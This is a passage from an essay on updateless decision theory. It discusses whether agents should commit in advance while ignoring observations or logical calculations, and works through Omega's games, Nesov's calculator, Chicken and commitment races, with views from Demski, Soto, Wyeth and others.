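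A third example mixes the two. Omega rolls a fair die and adds 761, and you lose if the digit of pi at the resulting position is odd. Digits 762 to 767 are all 9s, so you lose whatever the die shows. If K leaves out those digits, you pay, because you give yourself an even chance. If K contains them, you refuse, whether or not it also contains the roll. Garrabrant's reader offered this as something Omega could do only with a digit. The reply was that other people can know the result of any kind of coin before you do.

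A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed sorting observations by what you can learn from them about other possible worlds. If you open a box and find it empty, you learn which worlds you might be in, since similar boxes are full in other worlds. You learn what working calculators show in every world when one shows you a particular digit of pi. The commenter added that there is "no clear dividing line", because how you sort an observation depends on which worlds you considered possible and how likely you thought they were.

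### The calculator that is usually right

In 2011 Nesov devised a thought experiment about a fact that fits more than one kind. A test asks whether Q is even, where Q is a number given by a formula too complicated for you to work out. You have no reason to favour either answer. You type the formula into an old calculator, which is right 99 per cent of the time and errs at random. It shows "even", so you write "even" on your sheet.

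Omega now asks you to consider the case where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. In that case, Omega will write the answer on your sheet for you. What should it write?

You could reason that Q is the same number whatever the calculator shows. You are 99 per cent sure that Q is even, so if the calculator had shown "odd", it would almost certainly have been wrong, and Omega should write "even". This reasoning treats the display as a mathematical result, which you keep in K and apply to every case.

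Or you could treat the display as an observation and leave it out of K. Odd and even are then equally likely, and the probability that Q is odd in a case where the calculator shows "odd" is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

Omega should therefore write "odd", as you would have done yourself if you had seen that display.

If Q is even, the calculator had only a 1 per cent chance of showing "odd", so Omega's answer rarely matters. If Q is odd, the chance was 99 per cent. Each answer's score in the table is how much it adds to the chance of a correct sheet.

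| How you count | Omega writes "even" | Omega writes "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the display, treat the "odd" case as certain to count | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Keep the display, allow for how likely the "odd" case was | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Forget the display, allow for how likely the "odd" case was | 0.005 | 0.495 |

In the middle row, the evidence for "even" exactly offsets the rarity of the case in which answering "even" would help. One reader saw the choice as a 99 per cent chance of doing better in 1 per cent of worlds against a 1 per cent chance of doing worse in 99 per cent of them. Being risk averse, the reader chose "odd", preferring to be wrong in a few worlds rather than run a small risk of being wrong in nearly all of them.

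The right row depends on what Omega does, and several readers complained that they didn't know what that was. One suggested saying "even" if Omega changes only the display, but "odd" if it fixes an error inside the calculator. The test from the coin toss leads to the same answers, since Q stays the same if Omega only tampers with the display. If Omega considers every case in which the calculator would have shown "odd", what you saw on the display isn't evidence about Q in those cases, and you have no other evidence.

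Another reader asked how the problem differs from one without any mathematics, in which a coin is tossed inside a sealed box and you use a scanner to find out how it landed. Suppose the scanner is also right 99 per cent of the time and shows "heads". If you hold the coin's position fixed and imagine only the reading changing, you should tell Omega to write "heads" in the case where the scanner shows "tails". If you consider all the ways the scanner could have shown "tails", you should tell Omega to write "tails" in that case. This version allows the same two answers, so the disagreement can't be due entirely to Q being a mathematical fact.

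A more reliable calculator makes the mathematics matter more, and a perfect one turns a coin-like case into a pi-like one. If the error rate is *e*, someone who forgets the display prefers "odd" for any *e* below one half. But as *e* shrinks, there are fewer worlds in which Q is even and the calculator shows "odd". If the calculator never makes mistakes, there are none, and it could have shown "odd" only if Q had been odd. If Q is in fact even, that is as impossible as the odd digit in Omega's game with pi.

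Suppose you do the sum in your head instead of using the calculator, and make a mistake one time in a hundred. The numbers are the same, but your result now counts as either a calculation or an observation of what your brain came up with. One of Nesov's readers thought there was no sharp boundary between the two kinds of knowledge, because people only ever observe their own reasoning, as they observe a display. Garrabrant also sees no meaningful difference between observations that take place entirely in the mind and observations of the outside world.

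### A line at the edge of the agent

The commenter's proposal to ignore observations but never calculations depends on such a difference. Martín Soto's first objection was that no sharp line separates the two. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that we can cleanly divide statements true because of their meaning from statements true because of how the world is. Quine thought our beliefs form a web, and that experience could lead us to revise any part of it. Soto wasn't sure this would cause trouble in practice, so for the sake of argument he assumed all the advanced AIs he was concerned with would draw the line in the same place.

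The commenter did not think the distinction was fuzzy. If you specify a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive, you can define an agent that never updates that prior on what comes through the channel but always updates on what it computes internally. Agents that draw the distinction differently could discuss the edge cases. Another participant defended the distinction by imagining an agent with unlimited computing power. It could answer every question that has only one possible answer, but it could still learn something new by looking.

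This is a good reply to Quine, since a designer can draw a sharp line even if nature doesn't supply one. But the line may separate cases that seem to deserve the same treatment. Nesov's calculator is outside the agent, so its display comes through the channel and the agent tells Omega to write "odd". If an engineer wires the same calculator into the agent, the display becomes an internal computation, and the agent tells Omega to write "even" if it regards Q as fixed.

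The commenter's claim that the rule never discourages clear thinking is too strong. Suppose the agent expects Omega to ask about a digit of pi, and could either look the digit up or calculate it. If it looks the digit up, it excludes what it read from K and pays if it loses, a policy with an expected value of $4,950 beforehand. If it calculates the digit, it will refuse to pay after losing, so it can't expect the prize. The agent therefore has a reason to look the digit up instead of working it out.

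Soto's second objection was that other agents might not follow the commenter's rule. He would gladly follow it if he were sure that everyone else would, but agents may start from different priors and commit early, and some may try to gain by ignoring what they could calculate. Appealing to the correct decision theory wouldn't help, because agents may disagree about which one is correct. Soto still thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, for reasons that depend on the particular agents and their values.

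The commenter asked why it should matter if some agents ignore their calculations, and wanted a bargaining example where this would be useful. Soto was short of time and didn't give one there, but the game of Chicken is an example. Under the commenter's rule, Alice swerves if she calculates from the other driver's program that he will dare, so a driver who knows her rule has good reason to dare. If she had ignored the calculation, she might have made him swerve, or she might have crashed. The commenter was willing to lose some value in such cases to avoid the problems of being updateless about logic.

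## Whether one rule can cover all three kinds

An agent that ignores its observations but always acts on its latest calculations at least has a definite rule, and the rule's defender accepts that the agent will sometimes lose out. A better rule would have to specify K, the knowledge the agent retains, for observations, locations and calculations alike. That could mean finding one formula that accepts all three kinds of fact as inputs, or one principle for how much of each kind an agent should leave out. Decision theorists are fairly close to having the formula but don't have the principle, and some doubt that any principle could work for every agent.

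### One formula

Martín Soto describes an agent's options without distinguishing between the kinds. He starts with S, the set of all pieces of information an agent could take into account. An updateless commitment is a subset of S that the agent will not let influence its actions. Suppose S has only three members: the result of a coin toss, the exit a driver has reached, and a digit of pi. There are then 2³, or eight, possible commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. Ignoring the toss and the digit is more updateless than ignoring the toss alone. But ignoring only the toss is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the digit, so an agent can't decide what to forget by picking a point on a single scale.

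Ignoring something in Soto's sense requires more than leaving it out of K. A driver who exits only when the sign reads "second" leaves the sign out of K, but his action still depends on the sign, so in Soto's sense he updates on it. An agent that ignored all of S would do the same thing whatever happened.

Real agents can't list everything they might learn, so Soto has them choose a program that sorts information as it comes in. A crude program could reject any statement that contains the word "Dare", while a more complex one could run a copy of the agent's full reasoning on every statement. The agent can predict what the crude program will do but not what the complex one will do, and the complex one may also work out what it was supposed to keep from the agent. Soto adds that an agent already learns something by thinking about how a program would treat a piece of information.

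The updateless formula picks the policy with the highest E[U | K, π] and then applies it to what the agent knows. It handles observations, and also location as long as everyone involved wants the same thing. It fails for Dr. Evil, and no choice of K would fix this, because U can't express his kind of selfishness.

The rule needs additions before it can cover calculations. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) treats all of an agent's later beliefs together as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. But at any stage a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices would be far longer than any it has priced. It therefore has no probability for the observation its policy should respond to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long statements, which would let the agent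 treat changes in price as ordinary updates. *Understanding Trust* conjectures that a few more constraints would make the formula usable, and admits that the version Demski and Soto built in 2023 was not very good.

The paper has firmer results about observations. It gives conditions under which an agent would have no reason to alter its own future choices, starting with an agent that compares whole policies. Suppose how well a policy does depends only on the agent's outward behavior. Then for any policy in which the agent modifies itself, there is another that produces the same behavior without the modification and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

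But an agent can't compare whole policies if there are too many possible calculations for it to list. If it chooses one action at a time instead, it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone offers it a red button and a green one, erases its memory, tells it that this is its second turn, and repeats the offer. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on its other turn, it presses red on this one. Demski and colleagues prove a stability result for such agents too, but they have to assume that these problems don't arise. They also have to assume something like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

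*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives some idea of how well the formula works once someone has filled in K. In its experiment, a learning agent that chooses among whole policies faced Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 per cent and both boxes when it was below, which was the best policy each time. But the researchers had given the agent a model of the world in which the prediction depends on the policy, so it didn't have to discover that itself.

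Demski points out in *Coherent Care* that the formula gives the best way to choose for a specified problem and prior. It doesn't give one way of choosing that is best for every problem, because the agent has to supply the prior. Causal and evidential decision theorists avoid this difficulty, since they need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers the choice of prior one of the main questions for anyone who accepts updatelessness. For example, he says it is unsettled which mathematical truths the prior should include.

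### Five ways to fill in K

Five rules for choosing K have come up in one form or another:

- **Forget everything.** K is the agent's first state of belief, before it has observed or calculated anything.
- **Keep calculations.** K contains everything the agent has worked out, but none of its observations and nothing about where it is.
- **Fixed stage.** K is what the agent believed at some set early stage of its reasoning, as in policy selection.
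- **Match the predictor.** K contains whatever stays the same in the alternative that the predictor imagines.
- **Revise the prior.** K gains new possibilities as the agent thinks of them, but not the news of which one is true.

In the table, a rule is sound if it leads to the policy that would have been worth most in advance, judged by reasonable beliefs. People who refuse to pay Omega will object to that standard, but their objection applies equally to every column. A question mark means the verdict is open to dispute.

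| Case | Forget everything | Keep calculations | Fixed stage | Match the predictor | Revise the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost coin toss | Foolish | Sound? | Sound | Sound | Sound? |
| Threat | Foolish | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound? |
| Motorway exit | Foolish | Sound | Sound | Undefined? | Sound |
| Ten deciders | Foolish | Sound | Sound | Undefined? | Sound |
| Digit of pi | Foolish | Toothless | Sound? | Undefined? | Undefined |
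| Slow predictor | Foolish | Toothless | Sound? | Sound? | Undefined |
| Chicken between two updateless agents | Foolish | Toothless | Foolish? | Undefined | Foolish? |

Forgetting everything fails even in the motorway exit problem, because the driver needs some arithmetic to see that his best plan is to continue with probability two-thirds. A logical inductor that has only just started can assign almost any probability to a statement, so Demski and colleagues conclude that its judgements about what to commit to would be basically arbitrary.

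Cole Wyeth, who calls himself a bit of an outsider to updateless decision theory, thinks this is what happens when people value consistency too highly. An agent that never contradicts its earlier self can't correct that self's mistakes, so if its prior was badly wrong, it may stay wrong forever. If the prior covers mathematics, one mistake in a proof may commit the agent to a bad strategy permanently. Wyeth spent a week asking updateless decision theorists how far back an agent should go to find its prior, and found no agreement. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case whoever built it had predicted its choices.

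Wyeth suggests that an agent should instead use everything it knows now to decide how to bind itself from now on. That would work for problems the agent can foresee. It wouldn't make the agent pay Omega for a coin toss it first heard about after losing, but Wyeth doesn't think we can reasonably ask for that. He admits that an agent able to rebuild itself from its first moment would do so while it knew almost nothing, and so would have much the same trouble with its prior. He thinks it might do a little better on mathematics, because it could use whatever it had proved by the time it made each change.

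An agent that keeps its calculations has the arithmetic it needs. It can do without its observations in K because its policy can still depend on them, for example by resisting threats if it has seen few resisters come to harm. The coin toss gets a question mark because of No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. Omega's arrival is an observation, so it isn't in K, and the agent pays only if its prior makes beings like Omega sufficiently more likely than beings like No-mega. The agent refuses to pay Omega in the game with the digit of pi because it has already worked out the digit, and it takes both boxes in the game with the slow predictor because it has already worked out the forecast.

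A fixed stage works if the agent can't yet predict the digit at that stage and the predictor stops at a later one. The rule doesn't ensure either condition, and stopping earlier makes the agent's other beliefs worse.

### Does matching the predictor do better?

Demski and colleagues use a version of Omega's game with a biased coin to support matching the predictor. Every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the game. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10.

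If all ten practice tosses land heads, the chance of another head is 11/12, and paying loses the agent an average of 83 cents. She should refuse if Omega imagines her seeing the same ten heads. But if Omega pays out according to how likely she was to pay, averaged over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should pay. Before the practice tosses, she can expect a plan to refuse after ten heads to save her an average of 83 cents a game in payments in either version. The same plan loses her an average of 76 cents in prizes in the first version and $4.55 in the second.

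If the agent's prior includes how Omega imagines the alternative, and she picks the best policy on that prior, she makes the right choice in both versions. Matching Omega therefore follows from choosing policies well from a good prior, so she doesn't need a separate rule for it. She can still use it as a shortcut when working through the whole prior would take too long.

The shortcut doesn't apply to the motorway exit or the ten deciders, because neither case involves a predictor. This is easy to fix by having the agent use only the information that is the same in every situation its policy affects. The driver then uses the map but ignores which exit he has reached, and each decider ignores her role.

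The mathematical case is harder to repair. In Omega's game with the random number N near 10¹⁰⁰, the prize is $10,000 if N is prime and the price is $100 if it isn't. Suppose you pay only if neither 2 nor 3 divides N. N is prime about 0.43 per cent of the time, which brings in $43 a game on average if Omega always rewards you. About 33 per cent of the time N passes both tests without being prime, which costs you $33. You therefore end up about $11 ahead if Omega, when it imagines that a prime N was not prime, still imagines it passing both tests. If Omega instead imagines a fresh number, you would pay for only about a third of the possible numbers, so you win only about $14 and end up $19 behind.

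If Omega holds the first two results fixed, you could add more tests. A test for 5 raises the profit to about $17, and each further prime raises it again, as long as Omega also holds that result fixed. But Omega can't hold every result fixed, because a number that passed every test would be prime. You can use only as many tests as Omega holds fixed, and mathematics doesn't determine where Omega has to stop.

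The same difficulty is worse for the digit of pi. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, Demski says it is unclear whether an agent in Omega's imagined alternative should be able to discover the digit correctly. He expects that if the digit had been odd, the agent would eventually have found it to be odd. To match this, an agent would have to forget every calculation that leads to the digit, but his expectation doesn't specify which ones do. The slow predictor is easier to match because he has to reason about the agent before he knows his own forecast. He therefore can't hold fixed her later calculation of that forecast.

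### Is a theorem a new possibility?

Revising the prior gives good results when the agent learns about a kind of threatener or predictor she had never considered. It gets a question mark for threats because she may let the threat itself affect how much weight she gives the new idea, and a question mark for the coin toss because she may think of No-mega.

The cells for calculations are marked "undefined" because Macé and colleagues set such cases aside. The natural way to extend their rule would be to decide which calculations count as thinking of something new. Suppose an agent proves that the predictor's program always dares. She already knew that he might dare, so perhaps she has only learned which possibility is true, and should leave the proof out of K. Or perhaps she has grasped a kind of program that she had never imagined, and should revise her prior. Soto notes that choosing a definition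 of awareness growth amounts to choosing an updateless commitment, since the agent updates more under a broader definition. The rule therefore specifies what she should do with a new possibility, but not which of the things she works out count as new possibilities.

*Geometric UDT* has a similar gap, since someone has to decide how to divide the prior into hypotheses. In *Coherent Care*, Demski notes that with a single hypothesis covering every world, the agent is an ordinary updateless one, and with a sufficiently fine division it updates on everything. The division therefore determines how much the agent forgets, so an agent that doesn't already know how much to forget can't use *Geometric UDT* to find out.

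### Can an agent have both benefits?

Soto argues that the gap comes from a tradeoff, not an oversight. An agent gains from using information because it can fit its actions to the facts. It can also gain from a policy that ignores a fact, because others then can't use that fact to steer it. In his view, the agent can't have both benefits in full.

Suppose, for example, that in the game of Chicken between Alice and the predictor, 5 per cent of predictors are crazy and always dare. Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves. She therefore loses 0.5 on average by always daring, and 1 by swerving whenever the predictor dares. Ideally, she would scare off the normal predictors and swerve only for the crazy ones, for an average loss of just 0.05. But no policy achieves this. Once she has scared off the normal predictors, anyone who dares must be crazy, so she would want to swerve. If that is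 her policy, the normal predictors will dare as well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing on decision theory prompted Wei Dai to propose updateless decision theory, objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid to learn. He said that updatelessness is what stops information from harming an agent. An updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for knowing things.

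Alice's case supports him on this point. She loses nothing by watching the predictor's move or calculating it beforehand, because she can still dare if that is her policy.

Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured the agents for illustration. But his trade-off is about whether to let an action *depend* on information, and an agent can get that wrong without being afraid of anything. If 20 per cent of predictors are crazy and Alice's prior is 5 per cent, she will dare and lose 2 on average, when she could have lost 1 by swerving. When she drives into a predictor, she will already know that he is daring. Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks updateless agents must avoid knowledge, but it doesn't settle which prior Alice should use.

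Another reader suggested that software could always fall back on what its ignorant self would have done, so that knowledge never hurts. Soto answered that the agent still needs a procedure for deciding when to fall back. If the procedure depends on the new information, other agents can exploit that, and if it doesn't, the agent has already decided without the information. He allows an exception for people who know exactly which situations they will face, though people usually don't. If you will only ever need a digit of pi to answer a quiz question, you can resolve to calculate it for the quiz and keep it out of every other decision.

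### Two agents behind different veils

Choosing a prior matters more when the other party is also choosing one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argued that an updateless agent tries to settle its policy before anyone else, so that others have to react to it. This works against an agent that updates, but two updateless agents in effect decide without seeing each other's decisions. Each also has a reason to decide earlier than the other, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". This leaves them less time to think, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action.

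An agent that acts on its calculations stays out of this race, but it gives way more reliably the better it predicts a stubborn opponent. The table therefore marks keeping calculations as toothless in Chicken.

Philosophers who use a "veil of ignorance" ask people to choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Demski points out that this helps people agree only if they step behind the same veil. We can reasonably assume that one agent shares a prior with itself, but different people's beliefs tend to agree because they have lived in the same world and learned about it. If they forget what they learned, they lose much of what made them agree. So Ann and Ben could each follow the best policy on their own prior and still end up fighting.

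Soto reports that Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to be clever enough to avoid such outcomes. Soto doubts this, because some tasks get harder as the players get better. A program that improves at Go finds it easier to beat a person but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also subtler ways to get a little more than their share. He grants that the first ability might grow much faster than the second, but thinks anyone who relies on this has to argue for it.

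Neither man has shown how common the harmful priors are. Soto thinks that agents which bet heavily on an early prior may not last long, since they do very badly whenever it is wrong, and that agents which always respond to others may also lose most of what they have to those who exploit them. But one objection applies however common the harmful priors are. As a commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observed, when a game has several stable outcomes and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on whom you meet. A principle for choosing K that ignored the other players would have to produce a strategy that is best against all of them, and no such strategy exists in Chicken.

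### Asking a still earlier self

An agent that can't choose the right stage of reasoning might leave the choice to an earlier stage, as Richard Ngo proposed. Suppose it can think until stage one trillion and *f* is the square root. It would normally choose its policy at stage 1,000,000, but under Ngo's proposal it first decides at stage 1,000 how to use the beliefs it will have at stage 1,000,000. Another such step would move the first decision back to about stage 32. If *f* is the logarithm to base 10, the agent would normally choose its policy at stage 12, and Ngo's proposal would move the first decision to stage 1.

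Soto thought the trade-off would remain however many steps were added, because some stage has to come first, and no earlier self has checked that stage's beliefs.

The regress could still help if the first stage had an easier task. A beginner who can't choose a policy for every situation might be able to choose "think for longer before committing to anything". Demski describes a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent decides how long to think before choosing a policy. For this to work, the agent's early beliefs must be good enough for it to recognise how poor they are. Logical inductors offer essentially no guarantee of that, since the known results about them concern the long run. Wyeth would be interested in a prior that made nearly every commitment look bad until the agent had become competent, but he doesn't know of one. An agent with such a prior might also commit too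 late, after a slow predictor had finished his forecast or another driver had thrown out her steering wheel.

In a reply to Ngo in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski says that an AI designed to forget too much may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one designed to forget too little may miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere who reason as it does. Demski would rather start from people's intuitions about what to ignore than trust a chain of earlier and earlier stages.

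By 2019 he still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but he no longer thought it made sense to be updateless about logic. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspected that there is no clean division between them. As a possible solution, he considered having agents learn to be updateless by working out from experience which possibilities their priors should have covered. Two agents who each built a veil carefully in this way would be more likely to end up with matching veils. But they would have to learn a lot first, and an opponent could try to commit before they finished.
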